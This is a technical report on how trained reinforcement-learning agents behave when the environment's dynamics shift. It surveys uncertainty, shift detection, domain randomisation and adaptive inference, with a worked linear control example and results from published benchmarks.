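# Learned agents when the environment's physics change: uncertainty, detection and abstention

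## What changes in a regime shift, and what it means to be uncertain about it

A learned agent chooses actions using a rule it acquired by training on data, rather than one an engineer wrote. Examples include walking robots and language models that operate software for a user. The agent trains in an environment with particular physics or rules, but may later have to work under different ones. A floor may freeze, or a company may change how its booking system treats cancellations without telling anyone. Researchers study how trained agents behave after such a change, whether their outputs carry any usable sign that something is wrong, and how else an agent or its operators can notice the change and respond.

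A *regime shift* is an abrupt change in an environment's dynamics, either between training and deployment or during deployment. For example, a legged robot that learned to walk on concrete might step onto ice. The robot's *state* s includes the angles and speeds of its joints and the tilt of its body, and its *action* a is a set of motor commands. Its *policy* is the function that maps what it observes to what it does, usually a neural network whose parameters were set by training. The *dynamics*, p(s'|s,a), give the probability of each next state s' given the current state and action. Pushing a foot backward on concrete moves the body forward, but the same push on ice mostly moves the foot. The dynamics have changed, while the policy is the same and the robot may have been in the same posture many times before.

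### What can change, and when

"The environment changed" can mean several things. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate them for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards for its actions. They start from everything that happens in one step: a state s, an observation o of that state, an action a, a next state s' and a reward r. The joint probability of the five splits into factors:

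p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s'|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s')

Each factor has its own mechanism behind it, and each mechanism can change while the others stay as they were. (The factor p(s) counts separately only at the start of a run, since every later state comes out of the dynamics.) For the walking robot:

| What changes | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | p(s₀) | Runs now begin with the robot lying on its side |
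| Observations | p(o\|s) | A tilt sensor reads two degrees too high |
| Execution of the policy | p(a\|s,o) | An engineer stores the network at lower numerical precision, and some commands come out differently |
| Dynamics | p(s'\|s,a) | Ice |
| Rewards | p(r\|s,a,s') | The operator now scores energy use, where speed used to count |

The change can come between training and deployment, as when a robot trained in a dry laboratory is put to work in a cold store, or during operation, as when the robot walks off concrete halfway along its route. Both can also happen. Wibowo and colleagues reserve "out-of-distribution" for the gap between training and deployment and "non-stationary" for change during interaction. Most authors use *out-of-distribution* (OOD) more loosely, for anything produced by conditions that differ from those represented in training, and this report does the same. It is mainly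 about changes in the dynamics, whenever they occur.

On this account, a shift is a change in a mechanism, and the data alone can mislead in either direction. Suppose obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The agent's observations differ from step to step, but the dynamics shift only if the rule changes, for example if the obstacles begin to move two cells at a time. A shift can also leave the observations unchanged. Suppose an agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but someone has also mirrored the camera image. The agent still observes "left" with probability 0.7, although two mechanisms have changed, and the difference appears only when the agent moves and sees itself go the wrong way. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to work back from observed data to the mechanism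 that changed.

The action a is the command, not the resulting movement, so noise that enters after the policy has issued a command counts as a change in the dynamics, and so does a weak motor. Changes in mass and friction also count as dynamics. Less obviously, lights that begin to move during a run do too, whereas a background that merely has a new colour belongs to the initial state. The classification depends on what the state includes. If s contained the friction of the ground under each foot, p(s'|s,a) would be the same for concrete and ice, and the robot would simply have reached a new state. But robots seldom measure friction, so given the state the policy observes, the law itself has changed.

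Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) draw an earlier and coarser distinction in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. They call a disturbance a *sensory anomaly* if it changes what the agent observes but not the dynamics, and a *semantic anomaly* if it changes the dynamics, for instance by altering gravity. (In image classification, "semantic shift" refers to the arrival of new classes of object.) Some changes are gradual. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe a delivery drone whose actuators slowly degrade until the learned model of its flight is dangerously inaccurate.

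These divisions matter because authors claim general robustness after testing one kind of change. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues chose to illustrate their scheme tested a change in observations or in the execution of the policy. In their own Gridworld experiments, no learning method did best under all five changes.

### Chance and ignorance

The robot on the ice cannot be sure where its next step will end because the surface is uneven in ways too fine to predict, and because the robot has no experience of how slippery ice is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference between these two kinds of uncertainty with a coin and a word. Uncertainty about a fair coin toss is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the process and more data would not remove it. A person who knows no Swahili may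 also think the word "kichwa" is equally likely to mean head or tail, but this uncertainty is *epistemic* because a dictionary would remove it. A single probability does not show which kind is present. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a guess from little data.

The source of an agent's uncertainty matters when the agent has options other than deciding at once, such as declining to decide, waiting, or doing something to find out. For example, a robot can reduce its ignorance of the friction by putting one foot on the ice and testing its grip, but no amount of testing will tell it where each small ridge will send its foot. If the agent must decide at once, the source may not matter, because the agent has to act on the probability either way. Bayesians often make this point, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant it.

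Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more data could remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small example in which removing it depends on the kind of data. A fair coin, tossed once and hidden, determines the correct label for every input in region 1. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the hidden one. However many training examples the learner collects, its uncertainty about region 1 stays at one bit, but a single label from region 1 removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce (*sample-reducible*) and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce (*mechanism-reducible*).

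Label noise does not change this result much. If labels in region 1 are wrong one time in ten, the epistemic part of the uncertainty starts at about 0.37 nats, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin, and by Young's bound it falls below 0.01 after ten labels from that region. Ten labels from region 0 leave it at 0.37. Including a few cases from region 1 in the training set does help in the long run, but *n* examples reduce the uncertainty by almost nothing unless at least about 1/*n* of them come from region 1. The construction is artificial, but it describes the robot's situation fairly well, since another ten thousand steps on concrete would not reduce its uncertainty about the grip of ice.

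Some researchers doubt that refinements can save the two-way split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the split too simple for machine learning, which needs to distinguish more than two concepts. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives an example where two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. One is based on disagreement among models, the other on how many models remain plausible. The field still uses both terms, and when the dynamics change, the useful question is usually Young's: which observations would resolve the uncertainty?

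### Measures of a forecast and of an alarm

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a robot gives a 90% chance of keeping its footing on each of a thousand steps and keeps it on about nine hundred, its forecasts are calibrated. Calibration depends on the conditions as well as the forecasts. If the robot still gives 90% on ice but slips on every other step, its forecasts are badly calibrated. Sinha and colleagues note that it is generally hard to keep confidence measures calibrated under a shift.

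*Abstention* means declining to act on one's own judgement, as when the robot halts at the edge of the ice and calls an operator. In classification, the idea dates to 1970 work on the "reject option", which lets a classifier return no label.

To abstain at the right moment, an agent needs a detector that scores how abnormal each step looks and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The *false-positive rate* is the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm. For example, ten alarms in a thousand normal steps on concrete is a rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold catches more abnormal cases but also produces more false alarms, so detectors are often compared across all thresholds using the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false ones). The AUROC equals the probability that a random abnormal case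 scores higher than a random normal one. If three steps on concrete score 1, 2 and 4 and two steps on ice score 3 and 5, the ice step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and chance performance is 0.5.

AUROC does not measure *detection delay*, the number of steps between a shift and the first alarm after it. If the ice begins at step 200 and the alarm comes at step 212, the delay is 12 steps. A detector can separate ice from concrete very well over a long recording and still sound its alarm after the robot has fallen, so Nasvytis and colleagues also count the steps a detector needs.

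### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose an alarm goes off. It might mean that the input is unfamiliar, that the dynamics have changed, or that the agent is about to fail. People tend to treat these as one event. Here are four situations that the walking robot could meet:

| Situation | Unfamiliar input? | Changed dynamics? | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh green paint on the concrete, with the same grip | Yes | No | No, if the gait does not depend on colour |
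| Clear ice that looks like wet concrete | Not before the first slip | Yes | Likely |
| A light parcel on the robot's back | Hardly | Yes | No, if the gait has margin to spare |
| A kind of kerb that came up twice in training | No | No | Possible |

Clear ice is the hardest case because the input becomes unfamiliar only once the robot has begun to slip and enters postures it never took in training. By then, a warning is much less useful.

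A classifier's low uncertainty about which label to choose is no evidence that the input belongs to any of its classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider a network that can tell cats from dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. It may choose one of the two labels with high confidence, because it learned only the features that separate cats from dogs and the airplane may have some of them. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data, reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network had never needed the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the detector could not use them. Relying on uncertainty can also cause the opposite error, in which an ordinary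 input is mistaken for an unfamiliar one because it is ambiguous and the network is rightly unsure of its label.

For safety, what matters is whether the model will fail. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors should be judged by the wrong predictions they discard. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they spotted unfamiliar inputs did not identify the one that was best at catching errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which considers aircraft that find the runway by camera. They keep separate monitors for conditions outside those the engineers designed for, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs on which the particular model will err. The designers' conditions are sometimes the easiest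 to check. For example, if a robot's manual rules out ice, a thermometer can help detect when the robot may be outside those conditions, regardless of what its policy would do there.

With a monitor for failure, it still matters whether the dynamics have changed. An agent about to fall because of a rare kerb needs a different remedy from one whose every step now has a different effect. In the second case, everything the agent has learned about what its actions do may be wrong, including how to recover.

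### A system small enough to calculate

One control problem can carry all of this in numbers. The state s is a single number, say the robot's distance in centimetres to the left or right of the line it should follow. The action a is a sideways correction, and

s' = s + b·a + e

where e is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn afresh at each step. The number b is the effect of one unit of commanded correction: 1 on concrete, less where the feet slide, more if the same command now pushes the robot too far. The aim is to keep s near zero, with the average of s² as the cost.

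During training, b = 1. The policy a = −s then gives s' = s − s + e = e, so the correction cancels the whole deviation and only the latest noise remains. The average cost is 1, the variance of e. No policy can do better, because e is unpredictable. After training, b changes but the policy remains a = −s.

Control engineers have long studied similar systems. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the control law for one with a constant but unknown b. In dual control, an action both steers the system and yields information about it. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) presents a linear system with a single state variable as perhaps the simplest example of the problem. It uses the term *certainty equivalence* for acting as though the best estimate of the unknown parameter were exact. The trained policy a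 = −s does this with a fixed estimate of b = 1.

The noise e is aleatoric, while ignorance of the new b is epistemic, of Young's mechanism-reducible kind. If b was always 1 in training and nothing ties the new value to the old, more training steps cannot reduce that ignorance. A single step under the new conditions can, because (s' − s)/a = b + e/a. At s = 5 the policy applies a = −5, and that step gives an estimate of b with a standard error of 0.2. At s = 0 the policy applies no correction, so the step gives no information about b.

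## How trained policies behave when the physics change

The policy a = −s makes no use of that information. After b has changed, it still issues the same correction for the same deviation, and putting that correction into the dynamics gives

s' = s − b·s + e = (1 − b)s + e

Each step multiplies the old deviation by 1 − b and adds new noise. If the variance of s is V at one step, it is (1 − b)²V + 1 at the next. For b between 0 and 2, the variance settles at V = 1/(1 − (1 − b)²), which is also the average cost; for any other b, it grows without limit.

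### From tolerance to runaway

The cost rises from 1 in training to 1.04 at b = 1.2 and 1.33 at b = 1.5. The policy tolerates the smaller change, which someone watching the robot would probably not notice.

At b = 1.8 the cost rises to 2.78 because the robot overcorrects: a deviation of 5 cm to the left becomes, on average, 4 cm to the right. A controller given the new b would use a = −s/1.8 and keep the cost at 1, so the entire excess comes from using the wrong b. The cost is also 2.78 at b = 0.2, but there the robot undercorrects, so 5 cm to the left becomes, on average, 4 cm to the left.

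There is no steady state when b is 2 or more. At exactly 2, the variance grows by 1 at every step. At 2.2, it rises from 1 to about 123 in ten steps and to about 4,800 in twenty, by which time the robot is typically about 70 cm from its line. The variance also grows without limit when b is zero, or when it is negative because someone wired the motor backwards.

The cost rises far out of proportion to the change in b. Raising b from 1 to 1.5 increases the cost by a third, while raising it from 1.9 to 2 takes the cost from 5.3 to infinity. A test at b = 1.5 would therefore be a misleading guide to what happens at b = 2.2. Nothing in the policy marks the boundary at b = 2 either. At s = 3 it outputs −3 whatever b is. Its corrections get larger at b = 2.2, but only because the deviations do.

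### Early experiments in simulation

Neural-network policies for simulated robots have many parameters, and nobody can write down their stability limits, so researchers have to change the physics and measure how the policies perform. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies at the standard mass and friction of several simulated robots and then ran them at other values. Ordinarily trained policies received considerably less reward when the friction differed from training, except on a swimming robot, which changes in mass and friction hardly affected.

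As a remedy, they trained a second network alongside the first to push the robot over. They reasoned that wrong physics has the same effect as an unexpected force. This is exactly true in the running example, because the new dynamics can be written as s' = s + a + (b − 1)a + e, where (b − 1)a is a push that was absent in training. Policies trained against the pushing network earned more reward than ordinary ones at most combinations of mass and friction. But the push (b − 1)a grows with the action, and once b passes 2 it eventually exceeds any fixed limit on the second network's strength in training.

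In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) ran a more systematic test on six control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop. Each task had three versions, with the physics fixed at default values, drawn from a range around the defaults, or drawn from bands just outside that range. For the hopping robot, the default friction was 0.8, the range was 0.5 to 1.1, and the outer bands were 0.2 to 0.5 and 1.1 to 1.4. Motor power and body density also varied. Success meant reaching a goal, which for the hopper was to travel 20 metres.

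One of the algorithms was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that improves a policy in small, bounded steps. Averaged over the six tasks, PPO policies succeeded 78% of the time when trained and tested at the defaults, and 71% when trained and tested on the range. PPO's combined score on physics outside the training conditions (the geometric mean of three such tests) was 48%. Results varied widely between tasks. On the hopper the three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%, while A2C, another standard algorithm, still scored 94% on the cart and pole outside its training conditions. The size of the drop depends partly on the ranges, which Packer and colleagues chose by hand so that a policy trained at the defaults would struggle in the range and fail outside it.

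Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that training scores were often a misleading guide to which policies would be robust to changed physics. They compared seven variants of PPO on five simulated robots and correlated each variant's training score with its performance under changed physics. The correlation was negative on four of the robots, between −0.42 and −0.63, and +0.32 on the fifth, though seven variants are few for a correlation. They also tracked a two-legged walker during training, and its performance under changed conditions rose at first and then declined while its training score kept rising. Smaller networks often held up better than larger ones.

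The walker's average reward fell gradually, from about 3,700 at the default physics to 3,200 and then 2,500, as Zhao and colleagues drew its mass, friction, gravity and wind from wider and wider distributions. The average could decline this way even if there were a sharp boundary, with some walkers falling at once and others hardly affected.

In another experiment, most of the variation in performance came from chance events in training. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained policies on one physics engine (the software that computes how simulated bodies move) and tested them on another. They trained 100 policies in each setting, identical except for the random seed. On the cart-and-pole task, where 200 is a perfect score, PPO policies trained on the engine ODE averaged 195 on that engine, with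 a standard deviation of 10. In OpenAI Gym's version of the task, they averaged 118, with a standard deviation of 66. Most still scored about 200, but others did badly, even though the policies had performed almost identically on ODE.

Transfer also depended on direction. Policies for balancing a pendulum, trained with the algorithm TD3, scored 112 when they moved from the engine MuJoCo to Bullet, but those that moved from Bullet to MuJoCo fell from 182 to 2.4. Each engine came with its own implementation of the task, so some of the difference may not be due to physics, though the designers meant both versions to be the same task.

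Policies can do similarly badly when the robot's body changes. Wibowo and colleagues revisited RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark that includes a test in which policies trained on one model of robot arm control two others. The controller interprets commands the same way on each arm, but the same command can produce a different motion because the limbs differ. They estimated that all seven methods lost 75% to 84% of their training reward. These figures are rough because they read the training rewards off published graphs, and some of the loss may have come from the arms looking different to the camera.

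### What newer tests add

Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark from 2025, disturbs observations, actions, rewards and the environment itself. Wibowo and colleagues cite its results for PPO on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy scored 5,751 without disturbance. When random noise was added after the policy chose its action, the score fell to 3,790 at a standard deviation of 0.10 and 3,072 at 0.15. Noise on the observations reduced the scores much further, to 901 and 616, although equal standard deviations don't necessarily mean equally strong disturbances.

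Action noise is a fairly mild change in the dynamics. In the running example, it adds to e but does not change b. With b = 1 and extra noise of variance 0.5, the cost rises from 1 to 1.5 and stays there, because none of the deviation carries over to the next step. A policy can therefore do well in a test with noisy actions and still let the deviation keep growing when the effect of its actions doubles.

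In all of these tests the policy stayed fixed. If it goes on learning after the change, what matters is whether it recovers and how long that takes. Wibowo and colleagues studied this in a grid of 30 by 30 cells where an agent has to reach a target without hitting any of ten obstacles. For 250 episodes the obstacles stood still. Then they began to move one cell per step, and the agent learned for another 150 episodes. The experiment compared A2C and PPO with DQN, an older algorithm that learns the value of each action and rehearses stored experience. These are the average success rates over five runs:

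| Algorithm | Before the change | Lowest point after it | At the end | Adaptation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| A2C | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PPO | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The adaptation score runs from 0 to 1. It combines average success after the change, adjusted towards the level before it, with success at the end, and divides the result by a penalty for slow recovery. The penalty is larger if the agent ends low or has regained little from its lowest point. After the obstacles moved, DQN came close to its old level, while A2C and PPO hardly improved on their lowest points. PPO had also learned the original task less well before the move, so the comparison does not measure adaptability alone. When the agent's starting positions changed instead, DQN scored 0.45 and A2C scored 0.72.

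Two of the component measures can be misleading. The measure of immediate impact is close to zero for all three algorithms (−0.008 for DQN), but the success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so the first episode after the change cannot move it by more than 0.02, however badly the agent does. The average recovery time is shorter for PPO (84 episodes) than for DQN (91), although only PPO failed to recover. A run that never drops below its earlier average is recorded as zero, which lowers the mean. Even DQN's result would be poor for a robot on ice, which would have to fall dozens of times before it walked well again.

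Most tests change one physical parameter at a time or draw them all at random. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) maps what happens when two change together. Its method keeps the training physics at the defaults and changes the reward. A search procedure proposes sets of weights for extra reward terms, trains a policy with each set, and tests the policies in 25 other physics settings, using only their total scores. It then proposes new weights close to those that did best.

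The resulting policies were tested on a 15 by 15 grid of settings, with each of two parameters, such as friction and mass, ranging from 0.1 to 4.5 times its default. The search had used settings up to 3 times the default. The policies still earned high rewards on most tasks when only one parameter exceeded that limit, but rewards dropped sharply when both did.

The running example shows the same pattern if the ground slopes away from the line, so that a deviation grows by itself. The dynamics become s' = m·s + b·a + e, where m was 1 until now. With a = −s, the share of the deviation that carries over is m − b. The slope alone, at m = 1.6, gives a share of 0.6 and a cost of 1.56. A weak motor alone, at b = 0.5, gives a share of 0.5 and a cost of 1.33. Together they give a share of 1.1, and the deviation grows without limit. The policy would have passed two tests that each changed one parameter.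 Other pairs of changes cancel out, such as m = 1.6 and b = 1.6, where nothing carries over and the cost is 1, as in training. The combined effect of the changes matters more than their number, and for a neural network that effect usually has to be found by trial.

### Training over many physics settings

*Domain randomisation* is the simplest way to prepare a policy for unknown physics. The developer chooses a range for each parameter that might differ in deployment, such as mass, friction or motor strength. At the start of every training episode, the simulator draws new values from these ranges without giving them to the policy. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn a high average reward over all the draws, which favours behaviour that works tolerably across the ranges over behaviour that is ideal at one setting.

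In the running example, suppose the simulator draws b evenly from between 0.5 and 2.5, and the policy has the form a = −k·s with an adjustable k. The deviation now carries over with a share of 1 − kb, and the cost at a given b is

1 / (kb(2 − kb))

This cost, averaged over the range, is lowest at about k = 0.6, so the randomised policy makes smaller corrections than the original. Its cost is 1.01 at b = 1.8, compared with 2.78 for the original, and 1.33 at b = 2.5, where the original's deviation grows without limit. The randomised policy does worse than the original at b = 1, where its cost is 1.19 and the original is perfect, and at b = 0.5, where small corrections combine with a weak motor to give a cost of 1.96. The boundary beyond which the deviation grows without limit has moved from b = 2 to b = 3.33.

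How much this helps depends on the range chosen. If b varies only between 0.5 and 1.5, the best k is about 0.93, and the average cost falls only from 1.099 to 1.091, because the original policy already tolerated that range. A similar effect may explain why Zhao and colleagues found no clear benefit from training their two-legged walker over many physics settings. At the widest variation tested, the policy trained this way scored 2,468, compared with 2,462 for the policy trained at the defaults. At the default physics it scored lower, 3,418 against 3,725. Averaged over all five robots, the same training did help.

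Usaratniwart and colleagues found larger gains. They compared PPO trained at the default physics, PPO with domain randomisation over 26 settings, and their own method of changing the reward. All were tested in 100 new settings, with multipliers between 0.1 and 3. The figures are average rewards over five training runs:

| Task | Default physics only | Domain randomisation | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
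| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Both remedies beat ordinary training on every task. But the test settings came from the same interval as the settings used for randomisation, so the table shows only how well the policies interpolate within that interval. The results also come from only five runs, and on the half-cheetah the standard deviations in the first two columns are about 1,500 and 1,800. The changed reward's advantage may come partly from picking the best of many policies, since the search could train up to 6,000. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated this effect from that of the reward.

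EPOpt, a stricter variant that Packer and colleagues tested, runs the policy in many physics settings and, after an initial phase, updates it only on the 10% of runs with the lowest reward. With PPO, it raised the success rate within the training range from 71% to 85%, and the combined score outside the training conditions from 48% to 59%. With A2C, it failed almost completely, succeeding only 2% of the time even at the default physics.

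Training a policy for the worst case inside a range can also make it perform worse outside that range. In the running example, k = 2/3 minimises the highest cost between b = 0.5 and b = 2.5, lowering it from 1.96 to 1.8. But the policy then fails to stabilise the system from b = 3 upward, while the one trained on the average would work until b = 3.33. The worst case in training was a weak motor, and the larger corrections that help there do harm when the motor is too strong.

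Whatever its k, the randomised policy gives no sign of where it is. Its only output is a correction, and for a given s that correction is the same at b = 0.5, at b = 2.5 and at b = 4. Since training rewarded it for working without knowledge of b, it contains no quantity that stands for b and that an operator could read. (A neural-network policy often outputs probabilities over actions, and whether those carry a warning is a separate matter.)

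### Inferring the present physics from recent history

A policy with a memory can do better than one compromise for all conditions. In the running example, where a single step already gives a rough estimate of b, it can pool the last *n* steps. The value of b that fits them best by least squares is

b̂ = Σ a(s' − s) / Σ a²

with a standard error of roughly 1/√(Σ a²). The policy can then apply a = −s/b̂. If the estimate is good, almost nothing of the old deviation carries over, and the cost is close to 1 at any b, with no need to sacrifice performance on concrete for safety on ice.

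The estimate takes time, however, and its accuracy depends on the robot's actions. Suppose b has changed to 1.8 and the robot still uses a = −s. Its corrections are large, and fifty steps are enough to estimate b with a standard error of about 0.08. Once the robot switches to a = −s/1.8, it controls the state better, so its corrections are much smaller and provide less information about b. Fifty steps then give a standard error of about 0.25. If b changes again, the window at first consists mostly of steps from before the change, so the estimate lags.

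Real robots have no such formula, because friction and mass act through complicated contacts. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for four-legged robots, learns the inference in two stages. In the first stage, which takes place in simulation, one network compresses the true physical parameters into a short list of numbers, and the policy learns to walk with this list as an extra input. In the second stage, another network learns to predict the same list from a short history of the robot's states and actions. The real robot cannot measure the true parameters, so only the second network and the policy run on it. During deployment, the second network keeps recomputing the list as new steps come in, while the policy itself stays fixed.

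Recurrent meta-learning produces a similar ability without a separate estimate. In RL², which Packer and colleagues included in their comparison, the policy is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step it receives the current state of the environment, its own previous action, the previous reward, and a marker for whether an episode has just ended. The simulator keeps the physics the same for two episodes before drawing new ones, and the network keeps its internal state between those two episodes. Training optimizes the total reward over both, so the network can gain by using the first episode to find out how the environment responds and the second to exploit what it found, although training doesn't require it to estimate anything.

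In 2018, RL², a method for training agents to adapt, was hard to get to work. At the default physics, it succeeded in 46% of cases with A2C and 22% with PPO, compared with 78% for plain A2C. Its combined score outside the training conditions was 34% with A2C, but this is weak evidence about the merits of adaptation because the policies often had not learned the original task. In a few cases RL² learned a task at the default physics but struggled when the physics varied. The one clear success was keeping a pendulum upright, where RL² with A2C reached nearly 100% both at the defaults and within the training range, and 82% outside the training conditions.

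Success or failure beyond the training range depends on what the inference does with histories unlike any it has seen. The least-squares formula has no trouble with a b of 6. A network trained only on values between 0.5 and 2.5 has had no occasion to output anything else. Assume, for the sake of calculation, that its estimate is accurate inside that range and stops at the nearest end outside it. The three kinds of policy then compare as follows, where "×" gives the factor by which a deviation grows at each step:

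| Actual b | Trained at b = 1 (a = −s) | Randomised (a = −0.6s) | Inferred b, limited to 0.5–2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | runs away, ×2 | runs away, ×1.6 | runs away, ×3 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.96 | about 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.19 | about 1 |
| 1.8 | 2.78 | 1.01 | about 1 |
| 2.5 | runs away, ×1.5 | 1.33 | about 1 |
| 3.5 | runs away, ×2.5 | runs away, ×1.1 | 1.19 |
| 6 | runs away, ×5 | runs away, ×2.6 | runs away, ×1.4 |

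Inference performs best of the three throughout its training range and above it up to b = 5, but worst when the motor is reversed. The robot then moves the wrong way, and the estimate drops to its lowest value, 0.5. The policy doubles its corrections, as it would for a weak motor, and each correction pushes the robot further from the line. The randomised policy also fails, but more slowly, because its corrections are small. An adaptive policy can thus fail faster than a fixed one under a change it was never trained on.

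Unlike a randomised policy, this one has an internal estimate that an operator could read. On concrete the estimate is near 1, and a move to 1.8 means that something has changed. The estimate is much less useful as a warning that the policy has left the conditions it was trained for. At b = 6 it is 2.5, the same as at b = 2.5, where the policy still has control. With the reversed motor it is 0.5, the normal value for a weak motor. Rapid Motor Adaptation has the same limitation in principle, since its second network outputs a list of numbers for any history it receives, with no indication of how well the list accounts for that history. RL² has no such list, and whatever its network has inferred is spread over an internal state that nobody designed to be read.

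## What a policy's own outputs say about its uncertainty

Many neural-network policies output probabilities, which seem to offer more than the bare correction a = −s. For a robot that chooses among a few manoeuvres, the network computes a score for each one, and a function called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The robot then draws its action at random from these. If the actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the network usually outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. *Policy entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are:

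H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 nats when each has probability 0.5, and 0.06 nats when one has probability 0.99.

A policy's action probabilities only show how it weights actions relative to one another, so low entropy does not necessarily indicate confidence, or high entropy doubt. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the available actions, so no probability is assigned to "I do not know" unless the designer adds that as an action and rewards its use.

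### Entropy reflects what training rewarded

Algorithms such as PPO raise the probability of actions that earned more reward than expected and lower the probability of the rest. If one action keeps earning more than the others in a state, the entropy of the policy's action distribution in that state approaches zero. The final probabilities don't show how much evidence there was for that action, or under which physics it was better. High entropy doesn't always reflect uncertainty about which action is best, because a perfectly trained policy may split its probability evenly between going left and right around an obstacle if both ways are equally good.

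In the running example, suppose the robot adds random variation to its usual correction, so that a = −s + σz, where z is a standard normal variable. With b = 1 the cost becomes 1 + σ², so training on cost alone would drive σ to zero. Developers often add an entropy bonus to keep the agent exploring. With a bonus of weight w, training minimises σ² − w·ln σ, which is lowest at σ² = w/2. If w is 0.02, σ settles at 0.1 in every state, a value determined only by the developer's choice of w. If b then changes to 2.2 and the robot ends up 70 cm from its line, the policy outputs a correction of 70, still with a standard deviation of 0.1.

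In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested whether entropy could detect new levels in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. They trained 40 PPO agents on four levels each, kept the eight that reached the maximum score, and checked whether entropy was higher on screens from new levels than on those from the training levels. The fully trained policies reached AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.76, which Sedlmeier and colleagues judged unreliable. Policies saved after the first of 150 training updates did better, at 0.71 to 0.78, but they had hardly learned to play, so their entropy is unlikely to reflect which situations they could handle.

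There is less evidence about changed physics than about new levels, which leave the rules of the game unchanged. Li's *RSCA* argues that policies for the cart-and-pole task become nearly deterministic and give no warning when gravity increases. It reports an entropy of about 0.01 for A2C, but that policy scored only about 9, while DQN scored over 250. The result shows that a useless policy can have low entropy, but it is little evidence of how a competent one behaves when gravity changes.

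A policy that receives only the current observation outputs the same action probabilities on wet concrete and on clear ice that looks like it, so the entropy of those probabilities cannot give any warning before the first slip.

### Why training removes useful caution

Ordinary training can also eliminate behaviour that would help in an unfamiliar environment. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain this with a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it reads the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so training teaches it to use the map instead of the windows. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps of new zoos, looking through the windows would work better there.

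The map shows where the otters are, but the robot has seen too few maps to be sure of reading a new one correctly, so the location is in effect hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues make this precise. Let D be the agent's training experience, and let M be a full description of an environment, including its dynamics and rewards. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over possible environments and uses D to update it to a posterior, P(M|D). At deployment, the real environment M stays fixed for the whole episode, and the agent observes the state s but not M. A decision problem with a hidden part is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the *epistemic POMDP* because the hidden part comes from the agent's own ignorance. If the prior is right, a policy's expected reward at deployment equals its expected reward in this POMDP.

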